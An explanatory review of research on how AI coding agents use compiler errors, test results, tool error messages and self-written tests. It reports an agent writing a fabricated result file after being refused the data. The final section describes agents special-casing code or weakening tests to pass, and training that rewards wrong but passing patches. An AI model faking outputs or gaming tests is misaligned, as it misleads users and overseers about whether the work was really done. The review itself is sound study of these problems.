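A failing test is often further from the cause than a type error, because it shows only the final output. Krishnamurthi and Flatt (2026), in *Type-Error Ablation and AI Coding Agents*, describe a function that lists the contents of a sorted tree. The function should join two lists with `append`, but it uses `cons`, which adds one item to the front of a list. For a tree containing only 5, the test expects `[5]` but gets `[[], 5]`. The type checker reports a conflict between a number and a list of numbers, and points to the faulty `cons`. The paper calls the type error a causal signal and the test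 failure a symptomatic one. The difference is one of degree, since a type checker can point to the wrong line.

### Sixty planted type errors

Krishnamurthi and Flatt tested how much the detail in a type error message helps an agent. They used Shplait, a teaching language that infers types by unification and can run programs with its type checker off. They took ten programs of 54 to 113 lines, including a shortest-path finder and a small interpreter, and made six broken copies of each. Each of the 60 copies had one type error, which made at least five tests fail.

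The model was Qwen2.5-Coder with 14 billion parameters. It worked inside aider, an open-source tool that applied its edits, ran the checks and returned the output. The researchers varied how much of the type error the model saw:

- *Test output only*: the type checker was off.
- *Minimal type error*: the model saw the two conflicting types, usually without a location.
- *One location*: it also saw the place where the conflict surfaced.
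- *Full trace*: it saw the other expressions that the checker had connected to the conflict, with their locations.

At the three levels with a type checker, the model also received test output once its program passed the type check. The researchers ran each of the 60 errors ten times at each of the four levels, for a total of 2,400 trials. They then repeated the experiment with the stronger Claude Haiku 4.5, both on the original programs and on copies with meaningless two-letter names in place of the real ones. The table gives the share of programs each model repaired.

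| Feedback | Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Haiku 4.5, meaningless names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test output only | 33.5% | 92.8% | 62.8% |
| Minimal type error | 41.7% | 93.3% | 54.0% |
| One location | 47.8% | 94.2% | 65.8% |
| Full trace | 52.8% | 95.7% | 69.7% |

More detail in the type error did not lower Qwen's total number of repairs in any of the ten runs. When the model succeeded, it usually did so with its first edit. The extra detail therefore seems to have improved its first guess but done little to help it narrow down the cause over several attempts.

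The single location was on the wrong line for 21 of the 60 errors, off by 1 to 44 lines. Krishnamurthi and Flatt saw no obvious link between this distance and the repair rate, but they didn't test for one because they hadn't planned to. They also warned the model in the prompt that the bug might not be at the reported location, and an agent without that warning might trust the location more.

More detail made some errors harder to repair. Qwen fixed the faulty `cons` in all ten runs with the minimal type error and all ten with one location, but in only two with the full trace. That trace listed nine locations, including a correct line near the top of the file, so it may have given Qwen more wrong places to edit. The opposite happened with one error in a queue program, which Qwen fixed every time with the full trace but never with the minimal error or one location.

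Detail made less difference to Haiku's results, with only 2.9 percentage points between its lowest and highest rates on the original programs. These were well-known algorithms, and Haiku often recognised them even with meaningless names. On the renamed programs, it did better with test output alone than with the minimal type error, so a type error without a location isn't always more useful than a failing test.

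The experiment also bears on the saying that a program that type-checks probably works. In 854 (97.9%) of the 872 trials in which Qwen ended with a type-correct program, the program passed all the tests. But each program had been correct until the researchers planted a single type error, so Qwen only had to undo that error, and it could also see test failures once its program type-checked. The figure doesn't show how often new code that type-checks will work, because new code can contain several mistakes or carry out the wrong plan.

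Krishnamurthi and Flatt call the work very preliminary, since it covers one language, small programs and single errors. They also point out that turning off the type checker both removed the type information and replaced a short message with a list of failed tests. The prompt mentioned a type error in every trial, even when the model saw only test output. Because of a bug, the minimal message sometimes included a location.

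### Failed tests, linter reports and "please fix it"

*FeedbackEval* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared several kinds of feedback on faulty Python code. Five models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, had one attempt at each of 572 repairs. The table gives the average share they repaired.

| Feedback | Repaired |
|---|---|
| Advice from a model that had not seen the solution | 48.8% |
| Report from the linter pylint | 49.2% |
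| A bare statement that the code is wrong | 53.1% |
| Failed tests | 57.9% |
| Advice from a model that had seen the solution | 62.9% |
| Bare statement, pylint report, failed tests and informed advice | 63.6% |

Feedback from failed tests improved results by only about five points over a bare request to fix the code. The linter report, which the study calls "compiler feedback", did worse than the bare request. In one case the code called a function with too many arguments. The test output included the error from that call, and the model removed the extra argument. With the Pylint report, which flagged unused arguments, the model tidied those but left the faulty call unchanged. An accurate message about another problem can therefore lead a model to fix that problem and miss the fault.

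The benefit of test output may depend on what the tests print. *Revisiting Feedback-Driven LLM Code Repair* (Lalonde, Keddache and colleagues, 2026) repeated part of the experiment and again found test output the most useful feedback in Python. On 50 Java programs with logical faults, it found no significant difference between giving GPT-4o-mini test output and only asking it to repair the program. The Java tests checked only whether a condition was true, so a failure would not normally show the expected and actual values. The sample was small, and a model had planted the faults, which may have made them easy for a similar model to repair.

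Han and colleagues gave models up to ten turns on 1,140 Python tasks. GPT-4o solved 50.8% in a single attempt, and compiler feedback did not change that figure. Results from some of the tests raised it to 60.5%, and results from all of them raised it to 67.6%. Compiler feedback plus advice from a model that could see the correct solution raised it to 82.3% without any test results. No ordinary check can supply such advice, because producing it requires access to the solution.

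Weaker models sometimes did worse with more feedback. Qwen1.5-32B solved 75.9% of the tasks with this expert advice and compiler feedback, but only 57.1% when it also received the full test results.

Listing valid alternatives in an error message may matter more than giving the error's location. *Structured Feedback Improves Repair in an LLM Agent Loop* (Ray and Goyal, July 2026) tested Qwen2.5-Coder 14B and Llama 3.1 8B on planning moves in 50 small text adventure games. After an invalid command, the model received one of four messages and tried again, with four attempts in all.

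| Message after an invalid command | Games won, Qwen 14B | Games won, Llama 8B |
|---|---|---|
| The original error | 14 | 8 |
| The failed command and its position, as labelled data | 18 | 9 |
| The same plus up to 12 valid commands, in prose | 35 | 29 |
| The same plus up to 12 valid commands, as labelled data | 36 | 29 |

Labelled data worked no better than prose, and almost all of the gain came from listing the valid commands. A test can't list every correct program the way a game can list every command it accepts. The closest equivalent is a compiler's suggestion of a defined name in place of a misspelt one.

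Ray and Goyal also tried 15 coding tasks, showing the model the result of one test for each. Qwen's first answers all passed these tests, so the model never received an error message. One answer still failed the hidden tests.

### Advice written for another reader

Some error messages recommend a next step, and an agent may follow it even when it can't help. Xu and Wu (2026) studied this with non-coding tools in *MCP Error Messages Written for Developers Hurt the Most Capable Agents Most*. They collected 3,001 error messages from 150 popular servers that use MCP (Model Context Protocol), a standard way for agents to call outside services. Of these messages, 949 recommended a next step, and about half of those steps depended on information the server couldn't have, such as whether the caller had a terminal.

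They then made tool calls fail in simulated tasks, such as filing a support ticket, and varied the error message. The five OpenAI models could call the service's tools but had no terminal or browser. In 24 of the scenarios the login had expired, and the models could have fixed this with the service's own login tool. The table shows how often the models completed the task.

| Error message | Average of five models | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
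|---|---|---|---|
| Cause only | 82% | 76% | 75% |
| Cause and a terminal command to run | 45% | 58% | 6% |
| Cause and the name of the login tool | 84% | 85% | 75% |

The useless advice did the most harm to GPT-6 Astra, the largest model of its generation. The model usually stopped and left the repair to the user, although the login tool was available to it. Xu and Wu think this is because newer models give more weight to written instructions. Removing the advice before the models read it brought the average back to 82%.

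When a rate limit blocked a caller for making too many requests, the error message "Wait before retrying" led to success in 6% of trials. Naming the call to repeat raised this to 88%.

When the mistake was in the model's own call, such as a number in the wrong format, the models did about as well with "Operation failed." as with a detailed explanation, because they could see the faulty call. A compiler error also concerns the agent's own work, but a mistake is harder to spot in a hundred-line program than in a single call, which may be why detail helped Qwen with type errors.

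A coding agent usually has a terminal, so the 45% figure does not directly apply to it. The agent could still receive advice meant for a person, such as an instruction to accept a licence in a window it cannot open.

### Whether to retry, change something or stop

In *Same Error, Different Recovery* (November 2026), Woo, Conde and Reviriego examined how presenting the same error in different forms affects a model. Across two experiments, they tested 13 open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters, mostly on simulated calls to general tools. Each error had one right response: repeat the call after a temporary failure, change it if the error named a wrong value, or stop and tell the user if access was forbidden.

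When the error arrived as an ordinary tool result, five of the six models in the main part of the first experiment retried the call after at most 37% of temporary failures. The same five nearly always responded correctly to temporary failures and wrong values when the error appeared in a note in the user's message instead.

In one version, the researchers also removed the failed call from the conversation. When access was forbidden, Llama 3.3 70B stopped in 95% of cases with the ordinary error, but in only 2% when the failed call was missing and the note was in the earlier user message, even though the note included an instruction to tell the user. Keeping the failed call and putting the same note in a new message after it raised the figure to 100%. Excluding the Llama models, the two versions did about equally well on average, so there may be no single best way to deliver an error.

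In the coding part of the study, the researchers inserted errors at 30 points in real sessions of the coding agent Qwen Code. Putting a note in a new message, with a sentence of guidance, raised the share of correct responses by 34.4 percentage points, to 55.6% for one model and 57.8% for another. This gain combines the effects of using a new message and adding guidance.

In each of six repositories, they also asked the agent to fetch data from a service that refused access, write a result file and run tests. With ordinary error messages, the agent wrote a result file anyway in 33% of runs with an 8-billion-parameter model and 50% with a 32-billion-parameter one. It never had the data, so it must have made up the contents. With the note and its guidance, it reported the problem in all 12 runs and wrote no result file. Twelve runs are too few for a reliable rate, but the failure is serious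 because a made-up file can pass a test that only checks for a file in the right format.

The system added no guidance to errors that could have several causes, such as a missing file or a non-zero exit code. These are among the most common errors coding agents see, so the agents must still do much of the diagnosis themselves.

### When the feedback itself is wrong

An agent can also receive false feedback. *Don't Blindly Trust It* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, June 2026) compared correct, misleading and missing tool results on tasks other than coding. On questions that required searching an encyclopedia, Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters scored 44.8 out of 100 with correct pages, 22.3 with no information, and 4.7 with the wrong pages. GPT-4o, a stronger model, was also misled, scoring 65.8, 52.7 and 2.8 under the same conditions. In a smaller test, Qwen solved 14% of arithmetic problems with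 a calculator that gave wrong answers and 52% with one that gave no answer.

The damage was much smaller when only the first search misled the model. Qwen then scored 39.1 because later searches returned correct pages. In coding, a stale compiled file is a lasting fault because it misleads the agent on every run.

Qwen often sounded doubtful but still followed the wrong information. A warning that tools might be unreliable helped only slightly. Filtering out bad results also had a limited effect, because the model then had to answer from its own knowledge. A coding agent is in a better position because it can read the source code or run a different check.

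### Instruction, evidence or sign of trouble

An agent can treat an error message as an instruction if the message gives the correct remedy, the agent can carry it out, and the remedy doesn't conflict with the task. A rate-limit message that names the call to repeat meets these conditions if repeating the call is safe. Repeating a payment call, for example, could make the payment twice if the first one went through but the reply was lost. Agents can easily overlook a conflict with the task. For example, models followed a security alert and removed a network address that their task required.

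Most compiler errors and test failures are best treated as evidence about the cause of a fault. The two conflicting types in a type error are facts about the program, and so is the value a test received, if the right code ran. The value the test expected is only a claim about what the program should do. The reported line is a good place to start looking, but the agent should trace the value back to its source before editing.

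Other messages show only that something went wrong. *To Run or Not to Run* (2026) separates output that helps to locate a fault, such as file paths and line numbers, from output that doesn't, such as missing-module errors, timeouts without further detail and bare test names. The study found that running code to reproduce a bug seldom gave its agents output that helped them locate it. After a message like "exit code 1", any edit to the code would be a guess, so the agent should first get more information, for instance by running the failing test alone.

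### Output that the agent never sees

The harness may cut a long message before the model reads it. Sehgal, Panahandeh and Ezzati-Jivan (2026), in *Context Is a Pipeline, Not a Window*, studied an agent that looks for faults in records of a computer's activity. Its harness shortened 3,827 of 11,189 tool results by keeping only the start of each, although the largest prompt filled under 6% of the space available to the model. In the shortened results, one list near the start reached the model 99.3% of the time, while another near the end reached it only 4.7% of the time.

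In a controlled test where the agent could reach the answer by another route, it still found the fault in all 15 runs with shortened results, but it typically made 68 tool calls instead of 53. In a harder case from a real system, the only direct evidence was in the part that the harness cut, and the agent failed in all five runs. With complete results, it succeeded in three of six. The study did not cover builds or tests, but the same problem can arise there. pytest prints its summary at the end, so keeping only the start of the output can lose it. The compiler error closest to the mistake is often the first in a long cascade, so keeping only the end can lose that error.

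*TurnCost* (Kumar and Pandey, 2026) found signs of shortened output in only 0.92% of tool results from 600 coding runs, but 367 of the runs had at least one such result. The true rate of shortening may be higher, because the collection left out runs that reached their step limit. When the shortened output came with advice on how to get the rest, the agent's next action was a narrower request in 76.9% of cases, compared with 44.0% without advice.

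It is hard to know how much shortening affects success. *Harness or Model?* (2026) compared limits of 100,000 and 30,000 bytes per result, but called its test inconclusive. The records kept only the first 2,000 characters of each result, so nobody could tell whether either limit had ever taken effect.

Losing most of a log may do little harm if the important lines remain. *DataTrace* (2026) withheld the build and test log from agents repairing data-processing programs, but kept an exact description of the failing test in the prompt. GPT-5's repair rate was 58% with the log and 62% without it, though there were only ten cases.

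Some harnesses try to select the important lines of the output. The one in *WatchPoint* (2026) merges repeated test failures, removes lines about the test framework's own code, keeps the expected and actual values, and then cuts the result to 3,000 characters. A harness that Claude Opus 5.5 wrote for *Singularity-Bench* (2026) saves the full output to disk and shows the model the beginning, the lines with errors and the end. The second approach seems safer, because the agent can go back to the file if an important line was left out.

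### Faults that produce no message

Some faults, like the one in the log function, raise no error. An agent can also remove an error message without fixing the fault. If it responds to a crash by catching the error and returning an empty list, a later part of the program may treat the empty list as a real result.

Sometimes there is no error message because the agent never ran the check. *Trellis* (2026) examined three open models and found that 24% to 37% of the attempts that produced a patch introduced at least one compiler error. Of these, 30% to 74% still had errors in the final patch. In 17% to 38% of the attempts that ended with errors, the agent never compiled the affected file after introducing the mistake. An agent can catch such errors by compiling every file it changed once it has finished editing.

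## Tests that the agent writes for itself

Faults that raise no error, like the one in the log function, show up only when a test checks for the correct result. A project's existing tests often pass with the bug still present, so many agents write their own tests, but these come from the same agent that has just written the code.

### The argument against relying on them

The argument has three premises:

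1. The agent works out both the code and the expected values from the same reading of the task.
2. If that reading is wrong, the expected values are wrong in the same way as the code.
3. A test only compares the code's output with the expected value, so it passes.

If all three hold, a pass can never reveal a misreading. Suppose the agent assumes that zero means "no limit", as it does in some programs. It writes `lines[-n:]`, which returns the whole log for n = 0, and adds this test:

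```python
def test_zero_means_everything():
    assert last_lines(["a", "b", "c"], 0) == ["a", "b", "c"]
```

The test passes, and it looks careful because it covers the unusual case. Someone who compares the test with the task will see the mistake, but rerunning the test won't reveal it.

An agent can also miss a fault without misreading anything. If it never thought of n = 0, it will neither handle that case in the code nor test it. Anyone who suggests trying zero can fill this gap, because the test is missing rather than wrong. A misreading is harder to correct, because the expected value has to come from something other than the agent's own reading.

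*Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) documents misreadings in programs that simulate how materials deform. In one task, the model Kimi K3 misinterpreted a material parameter and used the same interpretation in both its program and its tests' expected results. Its tests passed, but four of the benchmark's five checks failed. A shared error or unchecked assumption was present in 71 failed submissions, 28.5% of those the study analysed. In another task, Kimi K3 replaced a correct expected value with a calculation that matched its program's wrong output.

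The argument doesn't cover slips, where the agent understands the task but makes a mistake in the code. If it means to write `lines[-n:]` but types `lines[n:]`, a test with n = 1 fails, because the expected value reflects what the agent meant. Crashes are even easier to catch, since they need no expected value. *Coding Triangle* (2025) supports this, finding that models' programs still failed some of the models' own tests, though they passed those tests more often than the real ones.

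### Tests written before the code

If the shared error comes partly from looking at the code, writing the tests first should help. Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, collected faulty programs that five models had written for short Python tasks. They then asked for tests either in the same conversation, after the faulty program, or in a new conversation that contained only the task. They counted a fault as detected if a test failed on the faulty program and passed on a correct one.

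Tests written from the faulty code detected about 14% of the faults, compared with about 25% for tests written from the task alone. Neither the number of tests nor their line coverage explained the difference. The tests written from the task alone were often less likely to trigger the faulty behaviour but detected more faults, probably because their expected values were better. A model that has seen the code seems to write tests that describe what the code does. Giving it the task as well as the code improved detection by only 1.9 percentage points.

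This weakens the first premise, because some of the dependence comes from the order of work, which an agent can change. But even the better method missed three quarters of the faults. Konstantinou and colleagues had kept only faults that at most half of the reference tests exposed, so the method probably catches a larger share of ordinary mistakes. A new conversation with the same model can also produce the same misreading.

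Wrong expected outputs seem to inflate test scores more than poorly chosen inputs do. In *Coding Triangle*, models' programs scored up to 5% higher on tests with random inputs from the models and outputs from a correct solution than on the real tests. They scored up to 40% higher when the models supplied the outputs too.

### Tests by another author

A second test writer might read the task differently. In *Who Verifies the Builder?*, Sion and April (2026) had Claude Sonnet 5.5 build three small services from written specifications and write tests for them. Sonnet 5.5 in a fresh conversation and GPT-5.5 then each wrote tests for the same services, starting from the specification and reading the code only later. The researchers compared the tests using 46 faults planted in correct versions of the services.

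| Author of the tests | Planted faults detected |
|---|---|
| Sonnet 5.5, as the builder | 85.1% |
| Sonnet 5.5, in a fresh conversation | 95.4% |
| GPT-5.5, in a fresh conversation | 85.1% |

A fresh conversation helped, but a different company's model did no better than the builder. The experiment compares only one pair of models, so it can't separate the effect of independence from that of ability. The fresh Sonnet also had far more work to do, including an extra round of tests for surviving mutants, so some of its advantage may come from the extra work.

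No misreading occurred in this study, because the builder's services were correct in all 15 runs. The builder's tests missed details that it had implemented correctly. In one service, a key that prevents duplicate payments had to belong to the user, not to a login session. The builder's code did this, but its tests never used the key from a second session, so they would still have passed if a later change had broken the rule. Tests that detect 85% of planted faults are still useful protection against later damage.

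*Accepted but Wrong* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) examines whether a model's test inputs tend to miss the errors in its own repairs. Four models repaired small programs whose behaviour had changed after an upgrade of Python, Node.js or SQLite, choosing from a menu of code fragments. They also wrote test inputs, and the expected outputs came from the program's behaviour before the upgrade. On the 21 tasks where every model had written valid inputs, a model's own tests accepted 16.1% of its wrong repairs on average, compared with 18.7% for other models' tests.

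There was no sign that a model's test inputs are especially likely to miss its own errors. The strongest model, GPT-5.6-luna, generally wrote the best tests, whichever model had made the repair. The researchers chose this analysis after seeing their results, and some of the averages are based on only a few wrong repairs, so they treat the finding as a hypothesis.

Code review gives some evidence for the opposite view. Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, asked ten models to judge finished code, and nearly all the reviewers wrote and ran tests. Three GPT models accepted 68–82% of their own wrong code, but only 37–52% of other models' wrong code. They were also less likely to reject correct code when it was their own. Both results would follow if reviewers tend to accept code that matches their own reading of the task, whether or not that reading is correct.

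A second model was also an unreliable check in that study. The researchers paired each wrong program with a correct one by the same author for the same request. The second model's tests failed the wrong program and passed the correct one in only 2–13% of pairs, depending on which model wrote the tests.

### 5,000 agent runs

If self-written tests were essential, agents that write more of them should solve more tasks. Chen and colleagues examined 5,000 runs of mini-SWE-agent on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified in *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests*. The table shows the results with the standard prompt, which recommends testing edge cases but leaves the details to the model.

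| Model | Tasks with a new test file | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.6% | 74.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 62.0% | 74.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.4% | 71.8% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 97.6% | 63.4% |
| MiniMax M2 | 98.6% | 61.0% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | 88.4% | 60.0% |

GPT-5.2 almost never wrote a test file, yet it solved more tasks than Kimi K2 Thinking, which nearly always did. But these models differ in many other ways, so the table can't show what the tests contributed. The researchers therefore changed the prompt for four models, telling GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro to write at least one new test file and telling Kimi and DeepSeek to write none.

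GPT-5.2 solved 359 tasks under each prompt. Each set included 27 tasks that it did not solve under the other prompt, which may be ordinary variation between runs. Gemini solved 5 fewer tasks when told to write tests. When told not to write new test files, Kimi solved 13 fewer and DeepSeek 9 fewer, though neither model always obeyed. None of these differences was statistically significant. Kimi also used 49% fewer input tokens (the units of text that a model reads) when told not to write new test files.

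The study counted only new test files with recognisable names, so it doesn't show that agents can do without testing. GPT-5.2 may have checked its work in ways that the 2.4% leaves out, such as running the project's existing tests or trying the function in a single command without saving a file. SWE-bench projects also have large test suites, and the result could be different in a project with none.

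The experiment also doesn't show that new test files make no difference. Each model attempted each task once per prompt. For Kimi, the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 6.4 percentage points to a gain of 1.2, so a loss that users would notice is still possible.

Many of the files also printed values without checking them, so they were not tests in the strict sense. For the five models that wrote enough files to compare, Chen and colleagues counted 44,196 statements that print a value from the running program and 8,796 assertions. With a line such as `print(last_lines(log, 0))`, the agent has to judge whether the output is correct. If three lines appear, an agent that expects an empty list will notice, but one that thinks zero means "no limit" will see what it expected and move on.

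### How much a pass changes

The BOBA study allows a rough estimate of how much less often submissions fail after a passing test run. Its ten agents worked through series of 20 requests on real Python projects, and hidden tests graded each result. The agents ran tests before 97% of 55,487 submissions. Overall, 8.6% of submissions failed the hidden tests for their request, compared with 8.3% of those that followed a passing test run.

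Of the submissions that failed, 59% had followed a passing run. These figures imply that about 61% of the successful submissions had also followed one. By Bayes' theorem, a pass therefore multiplies the odds that the change is correct by only 1.04.

That estimate understates what the tests achieved. When a test exposes a mistake, the agent normally corrects it before submitting, so the figures count only the faults that remained. The figures also include runs of the project's existing tests. Some of the hidden tests may have been unfair, since a model that reviewed the failures flagged a possible problem with the benchmark in about a third of them. Still, by the time an agent submits its change, a pass on its own tests is very weak evidence that the hidden tests will pass.

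### Missing inputs and wrong expected values

*Beyond Coverage and Mutation* (Shi, Luo and colleagues, October 2026) examined which inputs models leave out when they write tests. Four models wrote 14,320 tests for complex Java functions. Where a function could take a missing value, the tests tried one in only 34.8% of cases. They tried empty inputs in 38.8% of cases and negative numbers in 23.8%. For true-or-false inputs, the average was above 93%.

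Human developers have the same habit, perhaps more strongly. *Beyond Test Presence* (July 2026) searched test files from open-source projects for a few standard edge cases, such as 0, −1 and an empty list. On average, agents' files contained 0.62 different kinds and human files contained 0.32. So an agent won't necessarily forget n = 0. But the count only shows that a test used the value, so it would include a test that calls `last_lines(log, 0)` and accepts any list.

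Some tests contain wrong expected values. In the Java study, 19.7% of the tests did not run successfully, and 15.6% of test failures involved an incorrect assertion, so these errors caused failures in at most about 3% of all the tests. Coverage can't reveal such an error because it doesn't depend on what a test asserts.

This figure doesn't measure how often a test and the code it checks share the same misreading. Shi and colleagues treated the Java functions as correct, so a wrong expected value made the test fail. If the function had contained the same error, the test would have passed and the figure would not have included the error.

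Wrong expected values can also cause false rejections. In part of the BOBA study, four models wrote test suites from the text of a request alone. The human developers' correct code passed these suites only 30–56% of the time. Many requests leave details open, and the models presumably guessed some of them differently from the developers. An agent that trusts such a test may change correct code until it matches the guess.

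### Mocks

A mock is a stand-in for a real component, such as a database or a file. Suppose the log project has a function `recent(path, n)` that reads a log with `read_log` and passes the result to `last_lines`. An agent might test it like this:

```python
def test_recent():
    with patch("logs.read_log", return_value=["a", "b", "c"]):
        assert recent("app.log", 2) == ["b", "c"]
```

During the test, `patch` replaces `read_log` with a mock that always returns the same list of three lines, so the test is fast and needs no file. But the agent only assumed that `read_log` returns a list of lines. If the real function returns the log as one long string, `recent` will return its last two characters, and the test will still pass because the agent made the same assumption in the code and in the mock.

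Hora and Robbes (2026), in *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?*, searched 1.2 million commits from 2025 for names such as "mock", "stub" and "fake". Among commits that changed tests, 36% of those by agents added mocks, compared with 26% of the others. The study did not measure how often the mocks hide a fault. Agents may also have worked on code with more outside components, where a human would have used mocks too.

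A test that uses real files or a real network instead of mocks can fail for reasons unrelated to the code. In *Beyond Test Presence*, agents' tests looked flakier than human ones, and careless use of files was one of the main reasons. A reasonable compromise for `recent` would be a test that writes three lines to a temporary file and has the real `read_log` read them. This would check both functions together without depending on anything outside the test.

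### A `make` that could build almost nothing

In *A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs*, Shafique, Miller and Heymann (2026) used Claude Code to write new versions of ten standard Linux programs from their manuals. Before any code existed, agents turned each manual into a checklist of features and then into tests. Other agents then wrote the program, and separate agents audited it.

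One of the ten was `make`, which builds software by following a project's written instructions. After the new version had passed all of its agent-written tests and gone through more than 20 rounds of audit, it could still build little beyond a simple C program. The researchers then tried building the Linux kernel and 17 other packages with it, including PostgreSQL and SQLite. These builds exposed many missing or incomplete features, which took about another week to fix.

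Writing the tests before the code didn't prevent this. The code could not have influenced the tests, but both came from the same checklist, and the tests did not always exercise a feature fully. For example, the new version of `less`, a program for reading text files, passed 1,217 of 1,221 tests even though it accepted eleven options and then ignored them. Some tests checked only that the program accepted an option, not that the option did anything.

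The PostgreSQL build was a better test because its instructions came from people who knew nothing about the agent's checklist. The instructions use features in combination, and the build fails if any of those features is missing. Few programs have such demanding users readily available, but an agent can often run its change on a real input from the project instead of one it made up.

The agents' own tests did help catch regressions. As the programs grew, new changes often broke features that had worked before. Shafique and colleagues report that the agents generally noticed and fixed these breakages when an existing test covered the feature. A test can catch a regression without matching the specification, as long as it records behaviour that worked and that nobody meant to change.

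### Tests that reproduce a reported bug

A self-written test is most convincing when it reproduces a bug that someone else has reported. *AgentBug-Smith* (2026) sets two conditions for such a test: it must fail on the old code with the failure that the report describes, and it must pass on the corrected code. Suppose a user reports that `last_lines(log, 0)` returns the whole log and should return nothing. The agent can turn this directly into a test:

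```python
def test_reported_bug():
    assert last_lines(["a", "b", "c"], 0) == []
```

Here both the input and the expected value come from the user, so the test depends much less on how the agent interprets the task. Running the test on the old code also shows whether it can detect the bug. The mistaken `test_zero_means_everything` passes on the old code, so this step would reveal the mistake.

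The test has to fail before the change because of the reported bug. A test that calls a helper function the agent hasn't written yet will also fail before the change and pass after it, without testing for the bug.

*Accepted but Wrong* recently measured a close equivalent, with release notes in place of bug reports. GPT-5.6-luna wrote up to three test inputs for each task after seeing the release note for a change and the program's requirements, but not the program. In 50 of 52 tasks, the unrepaired program visibly failed once the tests included these inputs. Tests with only typical inputs accepted 41.0% of the wrong candidate repairs. Adding the model's inputs reduced this to 7.0% without causing the tests to reject any more correct repairs.

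Three of the model's inputs happened to match hidden ones, and without them the rate was 9.0%. The setting was also favourable, because the old program supplied the expected outputs. A developer fixing an ordinary bug can't get the expected outputs from the old program, because its output is wrong.

The results were less consistent when models wrote whole programs instead of choosing from a menu. Adding one input based on the release note helped the tests reject wrong programs that ran cleanly on a typical input. For gpt-oss-20b, the share of these programs that the tests accepted fell from 51.7% to 11.4%. GPT-5.6-luna, the stronger model, wrote few wrong programs, but the share accepted fell only from 71.3% to 48.1%.

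Without a description of the bug, models rarely write a test that reveals it. According to *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (2026), only 2.98% of the tests that models wrote from buggy code failed on that code and passed on the fixed version. Many others treated the buggy behaviour as correct. An agent should therefore write the test from the bug report before it studies the function.

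Even a good reproducing test covers only the case in the report. The agent doesn't have the reference patch, so it can only check that the test passes with its own repair, which may be wrong in other cases. If the agent replaces `lines[-n:]` with `lines[len(lines) - n:]`, `test_reported_bug` fails before the change and passes after it. But the new code returns the wrong lines for n = 4 on a three-line log, which the old code handled correctly. To catch that, the agent needs another test with n larger than the number of lines in the log, and the user's report gives it no reason to write one.

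## How agents behave when passing the checks is the goal

Passing the tests can itself become the goal. A user may tell an agent to work until the tests pass, a program may keep whichever of many attempts scores best, and a company may train a model by rewarding passes. A pass can then be weaker evidence that the change is correct. The agent may stop at the first version that passes, even if that version is wrong. Choosing a passing attempt from many may select a wrong one that passed by luck. The agent may also get the pass without doing the task, either by special-casing (writing code just to produce the outputs the tests expect) or by weakening the tests. Only special-casing and weakening the tests are cheating, but the output is "all tests passed" in every case.

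### Stopping at the first pass

Suppose an agent first writes the log function as `lines[n:]`. The project's only test checks that the function returns the last two of three lines, and it fails because the function returns just one. The agent adds the missing minus sign, the test passes, and the agent stops. The test helped it fix a mistake, but `lines[-n:]` is still wrong for n = 0.

An agent that treats passing the tests as the end of the task stops at the first version that passes, whether or not it is correct. That version is usually correct if the tests are good, but if the only test checks n = 2, the code may work only for that input.

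### Picking from many attempts

Some systems have an agent attempt the same task many times and keep an attempt that passes. Suppose every attempt is wrong, and each passes the tests with probability f. One attempt fails with probability 1 − f. If the attempts are independent, all k of them fail with probability (1 − f)^k. The probability that at least one passes is therefore:

```text
P(at least one wrong attempt passes) = 1 − (1 − f)^k
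```

If a test suite passes one in ten wrong changes, and an agent submits ten wrong changes whose results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%.

| Share of wrong changes that pass (f) | 1 attempt | 5 attempts | 10 attempts | 50 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1% | 5% | 10% | 39% |
| 0.10 | 10% | 41% | 65% | 99% |
| 0.40 | 40% | 92% | 99% | nearly 100% |

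Attempts by the same model are rarely independent. If a model misreads the task the same way ten times and writes much the same program each time, the tests will accept all ten or none, and the probability of passing stays at 10%. Zhang (2026) stresses in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* that a weak test suite accepts the same wrong program every time it appears. However, an agent that uses failed tests to revise its code can do better than the formula predicts, because later attempts are more likely to pass than the first.

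Retrying until the checks pass can also lower the share of passing changes that are correct. Suppose an agent has 100 tasks. It gets 60 right at the first attempt, and all of these pass. It misunderstands the other 40, so every attempt at them is wrong, but each attempt has a 10% chance of passing. With one attempt per task, 64 changes pass, and 94% of them are correct. With up to ten attempts per task, about 86 changes pass, but the 22 extra ones are all wrong, so only 70% of the passing changes are correct.

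Retrying helps when an agent gets a task right only some of the time. But Zhang cites a 2024 finding by Stroebl and colleagues that the gain from retrying until the checks pass is limited, however much computing power the agent has, because checks sometimes accept wrong solutions.

### Training on test results

Companies also use test results to train coding models. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, a program scores each attempt, and training makes the behaviour that scored well more likely. For coding tasks, the score usually comes from hidden tests. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) points out that training reinforces any behaviour that earns the reward, whether or not it solves the task. So if incorrect code passes the tests, training reinforces the behaviour that produced it.

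*What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measured how common these are in SWE-Gym, a collection of training tasks built much like SWE-bench. The paper's training method has the model attempt each task eight times and favours the attempts that scored above the group's average. If two correct patches and one wrong patch pass while the other five fail, training makes all three passing patches more likely.

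The researchers collected 1,854 different patches that were written by a 9-billion-parameter model and passed the hidden tests. They counted 26.1% as wrong because two AI models judged them incorrect and a script showed that they had broken something. Another 37.3% were uncertain. Two of the researchers also checked 15 of the supposedly wrong patches by hand. One agreed that 10 were wrong and the other agreed on 12, so some of the 26.1% may have been correct.

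The researchers then added tests that caught about a quarter of the wrong patches and trained the model again, but its scores on other benchmarks did not change detectably. When they repaired or removed tasks whose tests rejected correct patches, however, the trained models scored 2.4 points higher on SWE-bench Verified tasks and 2.7 points higher on SWE-bench Pro.

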